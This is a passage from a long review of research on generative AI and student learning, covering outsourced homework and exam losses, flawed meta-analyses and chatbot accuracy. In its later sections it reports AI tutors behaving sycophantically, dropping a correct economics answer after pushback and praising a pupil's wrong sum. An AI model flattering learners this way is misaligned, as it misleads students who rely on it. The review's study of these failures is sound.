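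However, the standard deviation of 14.7 points makes the fall look smaller, because it includes the gap that opened up between users and non-users. In September 2022, when hardly any students used AI, the standard deviation of the averaged scores was only about 11 points, which would make the fall about 1.8 SD.

Strömberg and colleagues point out that students with a plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment scored 17% lower in maths, close to the 22% loss among the Chinese students. But marks in the Turkish experiment were low, so 17% was only 0.2 SD, and the Chinese loss is about four times as large in standard deviations. Some of the difference is to be expected, since the Turkish students missed a few hours of practice and many of the Chinese students missed months.

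Even so, 0.84 SD is a great deal of learning, and would equal about four years of school by the OECD's yardstick for PISA. That conversion exaggerates, because students in one county differ less than students across a whole country. The monthly exams also test recent lessons, so a student who skipped the homework could do very badly without having forgotten anything from earlier years. But that doesn't explain the results of the entrance exams, which cover years of material and show estimated losses just as large.

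### Could something else explain the fall?

The starting dates are a weakness, because students reported them from memory, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told students to check when they had registered with each app, but nobody knows how many did. The researchers reply that if students had given dates that were too late, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported dates, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build up more slowly than it did, without changing its final size. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that some students inferred the date from their marks. A student whose marks had dropped in the spring of 2024 might assume the AI habit began then, which would produce a fall in scores right after the reported date.

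The earliest reported start dates are especially hard to accept. One group of students said they started in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Doubao, which became one of the county's favourite chatbots, came out only in August 2023. Yet the earliest users have the largest estimated losses, about 25% in early 2023 for students who had started five months before. These students may have misremembered, or counted an older homework app as AI. The tools of 2022 seem unlikely to have done a teenager's homework in nine subjects well enough to cause the biggest losses in the study.

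This matters most for the entrance exams. The figures of 18% and 24% apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years by June 2025, which means they reported starting by June 2023, when few did. Across all users, most of whom had started much later, the estimated loss on the entrance exams was 5 to 7%, or roughly 0.3 to 0.5 SD. That average may understate the eventual harm, because many of these students had used AI for only a few months, but it depends much less on the doubtful dates. On the monthly exams, students who started in January 2025 had lost about 16% five months later. This is the latest estimate and probably the most relevant to today's tools.

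Though a minority, the students who never used AI resembled the users in earlier exam scores, family income and almost everything else the researchers measured. Strömberg and colleagues found the same 20% loss when they added students who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group. Non-users' scores did not depend on how many of their classmates used AI, so there is no sign that users distracted them. Teachers set the monthly exams themselves and could have made them easier as their classes got weaker, but the loss was 23% on exams that were the same in every school in the county.

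Students' scores did not start to slip before they took up AI, which suggests that falling grades did not drive them to it. A sudden event could still cause both at once. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to find work in another region. The child's marks drop, and the child turns to a chatbot for the help the parents used to give. The researchers answer that students who do not use AI almost never suffer a fall this large. In 212,370 comparisons over six months or more, the average score of a student without AI fell by 12 points or more only four times. Demombynes accepts that family upheavals cannot fully explain the decline and expects any correction for them to be small.

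That answer is strong if the data are sound, but among thousands of teenagers, one would expect illness, bereavement, family breakdown or loss of interest to cause more than four such falls. In these records, students' marks barely moved for any reason except AI. Averaging over many exams may smooth out most of the ups and downs, but the small number of falls is still a good reason to want the same analysis from another county.

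### Did the county's results fall?

If AI lowers each user's scores this much and 80% of students use it, the county's average score should be lower too. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average exam score across all students by 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025. To get these figures, they multiplied the average loss per user by the share of users. They did not compare the county's entrance exam results with those of earlier years or of places where fewer students used AI.

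Such a comparison would be a valuable check, because outside experts set and mark the entrance exams. A drop of several per cent in one county should be visible, unless AI had spread just as fast in the rest of the province. In that case, students across the province would have done worse, and colleges that admit students by rank would still have filled their places.

The researchers also explain why there was no outcry. Most users had started recently, so the average did not yet reflect the full effect. A teacher usually sees a student in one subject, where falls of this size occur about 4% of the time without AI. Parents see all the marks, but the decline takes six months, and good homework marks may reassure them in the meantime. Like the students in the Turkish experiment, the users may not have realised that they were learning less.

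Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, mentions two further limitations. The platform measures homework time only indirectly, since a student can open an assignment and go to dinner, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Neither limitation is likely to make a large loss appear where there was none, so the direction of the result is much easier to believe than its size. The loss grows with reported use, appears in every subject and is concentrated among students who rushed their homework, and randomized experiments have found losses of the same kind. But 1.4 SD should not be used to predict the loss elsewhere until other researchers have found a similar one.

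### Word problems and graph problems in the United States

American records allow a test that doesn't rely on students' memories. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problem on ALEKS, a McGraw Hill maths platform that more than four million students use each year. Word problems, such as a question about mixing two solutions, consist entirely of text, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students began handing their practice to AI after ChatGPT came out, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems.

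This is another difference-in-differences comparison, but between kinds of problem rather than groups of students. Anything that affects both kinds equally, such as a weaker intake or a change to the website, cancels out. The researchers used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Time on graph problems stayed about the same throughout.

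The researchers used a placement test on the same platform to check whether students had become better at word problems, perhaps because chatbots had taught them well. More than 400 colleges use the test to decide which maths course a new student should take. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Students at home sped up on word problems by about 12% relative to graph problems, while supervised students did not speed up. A real gain in skill would have shown up in both groups, so the extra speed at home almost certainly came from outside help.

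To measure retention, Rismanchian and colleagues used the one question in thirty that the placement software picks at random, regardless of the student's level. The supervised students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, while the odds for students working unsupervised at home rose by 85%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if students had previously got 70% of the word problems right, that figure would fall to about 64% under supervision and rise to about 81% at home.

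The retention result is less certain than the results on time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the true fall in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The retention records begin in 2020, so the period before ChatGPT coincides with the pandemic. The researchers had no record of who used AI, and the people whose practice sped up were not the ones who took the placement test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill and the fifth has been an intern there, though a finding that students learn less from the company's homework is unlikely to help its business.

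The paper identifies no other single explanation that predicts the whole pattern, including the opposite results at home and under supervision, but a combination of two causes might. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and American students' reading scores were falling before ChatGPT existed. Weaker reading could have lowered supervised scores on word problems, while students at home could have made up for it by using AI during the test. The study therefore gives strong evidence that students hand word problems to AI when they can, and weaker evidence that this is why they later remember less.

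A 25% fall in odds is about 0.16 SD by a common conversion (multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3 ÷ π). That is close to the loss in the Turkish experiment and far below the Chinese estimate. It is an average over all students, including those who never used AI, so the loss among users would be larger. But even if only half of the students had used AI, the average loss among users would be about 0.3 SD.

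### Higher grades for unsupervised work

At a large Texas university, grades have risen without a matching rise in exam results. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed more than 500,000 of the university's grades from 2018 to 2025, using a language model to judge from each syllabus how much of the coursework AI could do. According to Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), the share of A grades in the courses where AI could do the most work rose by 13 percentage points, about 30% above its 2022 level, which implies a rise from roughly 43% to 56%. The increase was mostly in writing and coding courses and was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that supervised exams showed no comparable gains.

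The Berkeley analysis shows that employers and graduate schools can now learn less from a grade based on homework than they used to. It does not show that AI lowers exam performance, as is sometimes claimed, because exam marks that fail to rise have not necessarily fallen. The problem with homework grades is more extreme in the Chinese records, where, among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest homework marks did worst in exams.

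*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a Brown University course in which students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm for which AI was supposedly banned. After the professor announced that the final would be supervised and in person, many students dropped the course, and those who stayed averaged 49% on the final. The two exams covered different material and the final may have been harder, so AI may not account for the whole 47-point gap. Deming thinks some students probably cheated only because they expected their classmates to, and that a ban nobody can enforce puts honest students at a disadvantage.

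### Teacher-assigned practice in Arizona

School records can make AI look either better or worse than it is. In the 2025–26 school year, about 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that can chat, talk and draw on a shared whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who solved fewer or none. Accelerate, the research organisation that commissioned the study, described this as about three additional months of learning.

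Two problems a week is a little over 50 in a school year. If each took five minutes, a student would have spent about four hours on Goblins, and it would be surprising if that produced three months of learning. A more likely explanation is that students who keep up with assigned problems also do their other maths work. The researchers compared similar students, but school records contain no direct measure of diligence. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized experiment to find out.

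The figures on use are more informative. Half the students did at least two problems a week, including many English learners and students with disabilities, whom teaching software often fails to reach. Jing Liu, who led the research, thinks they liked talking aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher, which could also speak Spanish and six other languages. Teachers assigned the problems, whereas students in the Tennessee trial had to decide for themselves to write to Khanmigo. However, two problems a week is a low threshold, and only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, the amount that makers of such software more commonly recommend.

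### How common is outsourcing?

The practice argument depends on AI doing the student's work, so it matters how often students let it. Their conversations with chatbots would be the most direct evidence. StudyFetch, a company with an AI study app, sorted a million anonymous conversations from January to April 2025 by what students wanted. It classed 2.6% of requests as direct requests for an answer, such as "Give me the solution". Another 41% were for an explanation of a concept, 23% for a summary and 10% for step-by-step guidance.

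The company concludes "with certainty" that its users do not treat the app as a shortcut, but the count does not justify that confidence. People who install a study app are probably keener to study than the average student, and anyone who wants an essay written can use ChatGPT. The result also depends heavily on how requests are categorized. A student who asks for step-by-step guidance may receive the complete solution, and one who asks for a chapter summary may be avoiding the reading.

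Securly, which sells monitoring software to schools, has records from a wider range of students. Its *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* covers chatbot use on school devices in 1,312 American districts. About 80% of the conversations were "educationally appropriate" under the districts' policies, and the share was about 78% in its *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026). But these policies mostly concern safety and subject matter, so a request to write a history essay could count as appropriate. The learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle told Education Week that he would like to know what students asked and whether the replies helped them understand anything. The records also exclude whatever students do on their own phones.

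Other estimates come from surveys and from students' work. Education Week (2026) reports that one in ten American teenagers told the Pew Research Center they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys, designed to make cheating easier to admit, in which 20 to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. They also describe an earlier study of how 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course worked and what they wrote.

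| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese students with over five months of AI use who finished homework in under 50 minutes | 81% |
| Strömberg and colleagues | The same students, in under 45 minutes | 50% |
| Philosophy course | Undergraduates with at least one sign of AI doing most of the work | 41–70% |
| Philosophy course | Undergraduates who relied heavily on AI for every written assignment | 20% |
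| Surveys designed for honesty | College students who admitted using AI to cheat | 20–34% |
| Pew | US teenagers who do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | 10% |
| StudyFetch | Requests that explicitly ask for an answer | 2.6% |

These figures differ partly because they count different things. StudyFetch counts requests, which can understate outsourcing, since a student can ask ten honest questions and then hand over a whole worksheet in one request. The Chinese figure of 81% probably overstates it, because it includes students who had AI do only part of an assignment or who finished sooner because a chatbot cleared up a difficulty. The 50% who finished in under 45 minutes are a safer estimate of those who handed over nearly everything.

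Students tend to underreport their AI use. In the philosophy course, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Surveys of American high school students have found no increase in admitted cheating since ChatGPT came out, which is hard to reconcile with what students did on ALEKS. The true rate of outsourcing is therefore probably much higher than the lowest estimates, but the evidence doesn't support a single percentage for all students, because the rate depends on whether anyone is watching, how much the homework counts and how old the students are. To measure the harm, researchers would need to link students' AI conversations to their later exam marks, which the Middlebury experiment did for only a few dozen people.

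## What reviews of the whole literature find

Each experiment or set of school records covers one group of students and one way of using AI. To get a broader answer, researchers average the effects of many studies in a meta-analysis. Some widely cited meta-analyses put the average benefit of ChatGPT at 0.7 SD or more, well above the gains in most of the experiments described so far. A journal has since retracted one of these meta-analyses, and reviewers who accept only studies with a sound design find much more mixed results.

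### How the choice of outcome decides the average

A meta-analyst starts with each study's effect in SD, usually in a version called Hedges' g, which corrects a slight exaggeration in small samples. The average is then

average effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

Meta-analyses usually give larger studies more weight because chance affects them less. The formula can average scores from essays written with ChatGPT and exams taken without it, so the meta-analyst has to decide which scores to combine.

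An invented example shows how much this decision matters. Suppose three studies each randomly assign 200 students to practise with or without a chatbot. The researchers mark the practice and then give everyone an unaided test.

| Invented study | Effect on practice marks, with the chatbot available | Effect on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 SD | −0.2 SD |
| B | +0.5 SD | −0.3 SD |
| C | +0.2 SD | +0.2 SD |
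| Average | +0.5 SD | −0.1 SD |

From the same 600 students, a reviewer who pools the practice marks will report that AI raises performance by half a standard deviation, while one who pools the test scores will report a small loss. If a reviewer combines the practice mark from study A with the test scores from B and C, the average is +0.23 standard deviations, so a single AI-assisted score can turn a loss into a gain.

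### Large averages and a retraction

In 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported an average gain in learning performance of 0.87 SD. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st, and it is nearly three times the average gain from human tutoring programmes. Wang and Fan recommended using ChatGPT widely across grade levels.

Six days after the paper appeared, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Another critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, listed mistakes in copying data from the original studies and asked the editors to consider retraction. The editors retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publication, citing "discrepancies in the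 meta-analysis". According to *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), the reanalysis had received only a fraction of the attention that the original paper did.

In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) found that some of the problems with the 51 studies were elementary. The set included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a study that did not compare an AI group with a control group, and a paper that was itself a meta-analysis.

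Deng and colleagues (2025) reported a similar average gain of 0.70 SD across 62 studies. Lawson and colleagues, whose article was accepted in June 2026, note the retraction of Wang and Fan's paper but mention no retraction of Deng and colleagues' paper. That paper has drawn a published critique, and Deng and colleagues acknowledged that many of the studies they reviewed had small samples, poor checks on students' starting level and simplistic tests. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, combined 464 results from 228 studies and found a larger average effect. They report a correlation of 0.53 between AI use and cognitive outcomes, which is about 1.25 SD by the usual conversion, but they covered many types of AI besides chatbots.

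Strohmaier and colleagues describe an audit of 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education, in which O'Neill (2026) found serious problems in every one. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, a November 2026 article in Education Week (Sawchuk, 2026), reports on a review that concluded the favourable meta-analyses were fatally flawed.

### Why the averages are probably too high

The most obvious fault is that some students could still use ChatGPT during the final test. In one translation study, the experimental group translated the test passage with ChatGPT while the control group worked by hand. Lawson and colleagues found seven such cases among the 48 comparisons that measured learning directly in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, and eight among 36 in Wang and Fan's.

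However, seven cases are too few to explain the whole result. If every comparison counted equally and the other 41 showed no effect at all, the seven would need an average effect of

0.70 × 48 ÷ 7 = 4.8 SD

Using ChatGPT in a test could not plausibly give an advantage that large. When Lawson and colleagues excluded the tests taken with ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group still did significantly better in 27 of the 41 remaining comparisons and significantly worse in only two.

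Weak comparison groups are a bigger problem. Lawson and colleagues checked whether the two groups in each of the 63 comparisons from Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis had the same kinds of teaching, equal practice at the tested task and equal time. Only six comparisons clearly met all three conditions. Another 20 clearly failed at least one, and the published descriptions of the other 37 were too vague to judge. Where the teaching methods differed, they favoured the ChatGPT group in 18 cases out of 19. Typically, students with ChatGPT received feedback or help with problems and the control group received neither. A gain in such a study may only confirm that feedback helps.

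Only one of the 27 comparisons that favoured ChatGPT was clearly fair. None of the nine that found no difference was clearly fair either, so poor design is not confined to the favourable studies. Lawson and colleagues' analysis therefore gives good reason to distrust the average, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. A school whose students currently get no feedback might also reasonably care whether a chatbot is better than nothing. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) made the harder comparison, between feedback from AI and feedback from people, and found no significant difference in learning across 41 studies and 4,813 students.

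Publication bias pushes the averages up further. A researcher who finds that a chatbot made no difference may never write up the result, or a journal may reject it. Small studies produce large gains and losses by chance, so if mostly the gains are published, the published average will be too high. Statisticians look for signs of this, such as small studies reporting much bigger gains than large ones, and then estimate the average with the missing results included.

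*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* corrects for unpublished studies across 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. The average gain falls to 0.20 SD, about a third of its uncorrected size, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.32 SD. A gain of 0.20 SD would still be worth having, and it is close to what several of the better experiments found. But this correction does not address published studies that used unfair comparisons or tests taken with AI help.

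In the same analysis, the predicted effect in a new study could be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 SD. With a range that wide, a school can learn almost nothing from the average about how a particular tool will affect its students. The results probably vary so much because "AI" covers everything from a grammar checker to a semester of tutoring.

Critics also complain that most of the studies are short. One meta-analysis, *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?*, found an average effect of 0.07 SD for programmes lasting less than a week and 1.01 SD for those lasting 10 to 15 weeks. This difference may not mean that short studies understate the benefit, because longer programmes also give the AI and comparison groups more time to diverge for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having different teachers. Long programmes also don't measure retention if they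 test students on the last day.

### Mathematics and programming

Meta-analyses of a single subject avoid some of this confusion. *LLAMA LIMA* covers generative AI in mathematics, and Strohmaier and colleagues update it every two months, which lets them correct mistakes and remove studies. The November 2026 version includes 37 studies with 6,061 participants and estimates the average gain at 0.52 SD, with a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.72. The average has changed as studies were added, from 0.42 SD in the second version, which had 21 studies, to 0.57 SD in the fifth.

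Strohmaier and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias, which seriously challenges the claim that the benefits of AI disappear after correction for it. With only 37 varied studies, though, a test could easily miss such bias. The studies also covered planned lessons and programmes, not teenagers doing homework with any chatbot they choose. Gains were larger when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction than when it replaced that instruction, and larger in group, teacher-led or tutoring settings than when students worked individually. This matches the trials of AI tutors, where supervised lessons produced the best results. Some of the gain may come from extra teaching, as in the Nigerian trial.

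The results for programming are less favourable. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised programmers' productivity by 0.33 SD. Its ten studies of learning, with 1,069 students in total, showed an average gain of 0.14 SD, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Three of the ten let the AI group use AI in the final exam. Whether the exam allowed AI explained more of the differences between the studies' results than any other factor tested.

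### The few studies that can show cause and effect

Researchers at Stanford University discarded any study whose design could not show that AI caused the result, rather than averaging everything. Their March review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), reported that only 20 of more than 800 papers passed, the figures that Riley cites. None of the 20 studied students in American schools. Many studies took place abroad or involved adults, and some lasted as little as 20 minutes.

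In these studies, students did significantly better at maths practice, programming projects and writing with AI. Their results without it were mixed, and include the loss in the Turkish high school and a semester-long university maths course in which AI feedback improved homework but not exam scores. In an English experiment with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered it better than those who used only the chatbot. The pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

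The Stanford group published an update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues in November 2026. The collection had doubled to 1,686 papers, and the number with strong causal evidence had risen to 52, of which 42 concern student-facing AI. Five of the new studies took place in American schools, where no such research existed before. Two of them compared sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing programme, with similar students who had ordinary English lessons. The Coursemojo students scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state test and 10.5 points higher on the Texas one. Neither study assigned students at random, and in the Texas study the two groups did about equally well on another standardised test.

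Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects. This supports the concern about outsourcing in the practice argument, though much of the evidence compares students who chose how to use AI.

The update also weakens the March review's conclusion that tools built for teaching are more promising than general-purpose chatbots. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation later scored higher than those who first got encouragement and hints. German pupils in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much from standard ChatGPT as from versions with added prompts about motivation or study strategies. These results count against banning only AI that gives answers. But the American students got the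 answer as feedback on their own attempts, and laboratory research suggests that this is when an explanation helps.

There is very little evidence on retention. Some American studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week. The longest delay before testing in the update was 45 days, in an experiment with 85 Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. The shorter preparation could explain their lower scores, but saving time is one of the main reasons students use the tool.

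The label "strong causal evidence" refers to a study's design, regardless of its size. Three of the new experiments had only 20, 22 and 24 participants. Most of the papers are also preprints. The Stanford reviews are therefore better at showing which claims lack support than at estimating how much students gain or lose.

### Other reviewers' advice

Most reviewers who do not rely on a single average have been cautious, including the OECD in the report covered by Hürriyet Daily News. In November 2026, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) found that some uses of AI are more promising than others but that almost all come with caveats. Rebecca Winthrop, a lead researcher on the Brookings Institution's report, told Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2026) that the benefits are real when AI is "used very narrowly" and combined with vetted content.

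*Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review by Microsoft researchers, finds no consensus on whether generative AI improves learning and advises teachers not to introduce it before students have mastered the basics of a subject. The advice is notable because Microsoft sells AI to schools. It is close to the compromise position, but it is based partly on the Turkish experiment and on a study in which beginners in Python were harmed most. The losses among Liu and colleagues' adults and among the strongest students in China count against that position.

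Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reports that a Harvard resource drawing on 5,000 studies likewise recommends different uses of AI at different ages, because the effects can depend on a child's age and the skills the child is developing. Stanford had collected about a third as many studies by June 2026, and only 52 of them met its standard for cause and effect. Few of those 52 involved young children, so advice for primary schools has to rest mainly on what researchers know about how children learn, rather than on trials of AI.

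## Is generative AI accurate enough to learn from?

Studies of AI in education usually record students' scores and seldom check whether the AI's explanations were true. The truth of those explanations is central to the reliability argument, because people consult a reference work about things they do not know. Whether a student can safely consult a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone will notice the errors.

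### What makes a reference reliable

Every reference work contains errors, so reliability depends on more than a low error rate. A work is also more reliable if readers can trace its statements to their sources and tell doubtful statements from settled ones, if everyone who looks something up gets the same answer, and if someone corrects the errors readers find.

| | Textbook | Encyclopedia | Chatbot |
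|---|---|---|---|
| Low error rate | Usually very low, especially after the first edition | Low, but uneven between articles | Low on common topics, higher on obscure or recent ones |
| Traceable sources | Named authors and publisher | Signed articles, or footnotes in Wikipedia | Links when it searches the web, often none otherwise |
| Same answer each time | Yes | Yes, until an editor changes the article | Not always |
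| Correction of known errors | In the next edition | In the next edition, or at once in Wikipedia | Usually only within one conversation |
| Sign of when it is unsure | Rare | Sometimes, such as Wikipedia's "citation needed" | A general warning; some models decline to answer |

Chatbots compare worst with other sources on consistency and correction. A teacher who finds a wrong formula in a textbook can have the whole class cross it out. But a student who corrects a chatbot usually changes only that conversation, and a classmate who asks the same question later may get the same mistake, a different one or the right answer.

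Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many of the answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent.

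Links to sources should make a chatbot's statements easier to check, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on them (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

### Why chatbots state falsehoods fluently

A language model learns to write by predicting the next words in a huge collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns to produce fluent sentences whether or not they are true. Many facts follow no pattern, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give birthdays as an example. Nothing about a person's name or career reveals their birthday, so if the date hardly appears in the training text, the model can only produce a plausible one. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has had only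 this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests reward guessing because they do not penalise wrong answers. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one mark, a wrong one loses one and declining earns none. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

expected mark for guessing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

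and guessing pays only when p is above one-half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the most widely used tests to change their scoring, because developers train their models to do well on them.

Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which rewards a model for agreeing. This is a problem for students because they often include a mistaken belief in their questions, whereas an adult who asks for the capital of Mongolia gives the model nothing to agree with.

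Some researchers think language models will always make some errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on every possible input. A model could still be right about an entire school syllabus, which is a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. There is also evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of how likely their answers are to be right, so a chatbot could in principle flag doubtful answers.

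### Accuracy in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them hard factual questions from subjects such as law, health and engineering. A model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is 54, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

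The published results make it possible to work out how two of the best models reached their scores. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, and had a net score of 46. It must therefore have got about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score of 54, and it gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions that it did not get right. If r is the percentage it got right, then

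r − 0.11 × (100 − r) = 54, so r ≈ 59

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is the safer reference for beginners, who can look elsewhere after an "I don't know" but have no reason to doubt a confident mistake. Both models should do far better on ordinary school facts than on these specialist questions.

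Web search helps models answer correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test by Google, scores models both from memory and with a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right from memory and 83.8% with search, and GPT-5 got 55.8% and 77.7%. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 78.9% and 85.6%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The memory and search tests use different questions, so the gap between the scores does not show exactly how much search contributes.

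OpenAI made a more direct comparison in 2025 by running the same tests on GPT-5 with and without web browsing. On the test where the model made the most false claims, the rate fell from 3.7% without browsing (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) to 1.0% with it (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Both figures are for the version that reasons at length before answering.

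That version also shows how quickly accuracy has improved since 2024. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers requests typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, with browsing on. In it, 20.6% of answers from GPT-4o, released in 2024, contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The rate for the faster version of GPT-5 was 11.6%, so a student's risk of being misled depended heavily on which version answered.

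News has been a weaker subject for chatbots. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on questions about current events and found a significant problem in 45% of answers (EBU, 2025). That figure covers more than factual errors, though people often quote it as an error rate. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Google's Gemini had a sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants was below 25%.

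A test from August 2026 is more favourable to chatbots, though it covers a narrower subject. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A pupil who avoids chatbots but reads only these summaries is therefore using a less reliable form of AI.

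### Errors in schoolwork

In 2023 the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment was right only 51% of the time on high school maths. Two years later, in the British trial of Google's LearnLM, the supervising tutors found factual errors in only five of the model's 3,617 drafts, or 0.14%, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). One of these drafts gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another had the Chinese characters for "triangle" in an English sentence, which would have confused a pupil but taught nothing false.

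The education company No More Marking worked out what this rate would mean for a pupil who used such a tutor in every maths lesson, with 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks of school:

50 × 5 × 35 × 0.0014 ≈ 12 errors a year

No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* argues that twelve errors are enough to worry about, since nobody knows how they would affect pupils without a human checking the messages. The true number could be higher because, as a reader points out in the comments, the human tutors' corrections also kept an early mistake from leading to more later.

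Tutoring requires judging a student's own attempt, and AI seems to be worse at this than at solving problems. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* tested seven AI tutors on 10,836 examples of feedback in formal logic, where a computer can establish whether each step is valid. The tutors were almost perfect when a student had taken the best possible step, but they too often rejected valid but roundabout steps and approved wrong ones. Their feedback is therefore most dependable for students who already understand the subject, and may leave others unaware of their mistakes.

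*EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up themselves, lists both failures among the things that go wrong. In its hypothetical example of a missed error, a pupil writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies, "Exactly right, well done." Its example of the opposite failure is a chatbot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

An AI tutor may also give the right answer and then abandon it. In an example from *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a tutor gave the standard economic prediction that employment would fall. When the student replied that the course notes disagreed, the tutor responded that "for the purposes of your specific course, that is the correct answer". A better reply would have acknowledged that some studies support the notes but kept to the standard model. Developers can't solve this just by making a tutor change its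 answers less often, because the student is sometimes right, and a tutor that never changed its answer would reject valid proofs more often.

### What happens when learners meet errors

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners notice a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it correctly.

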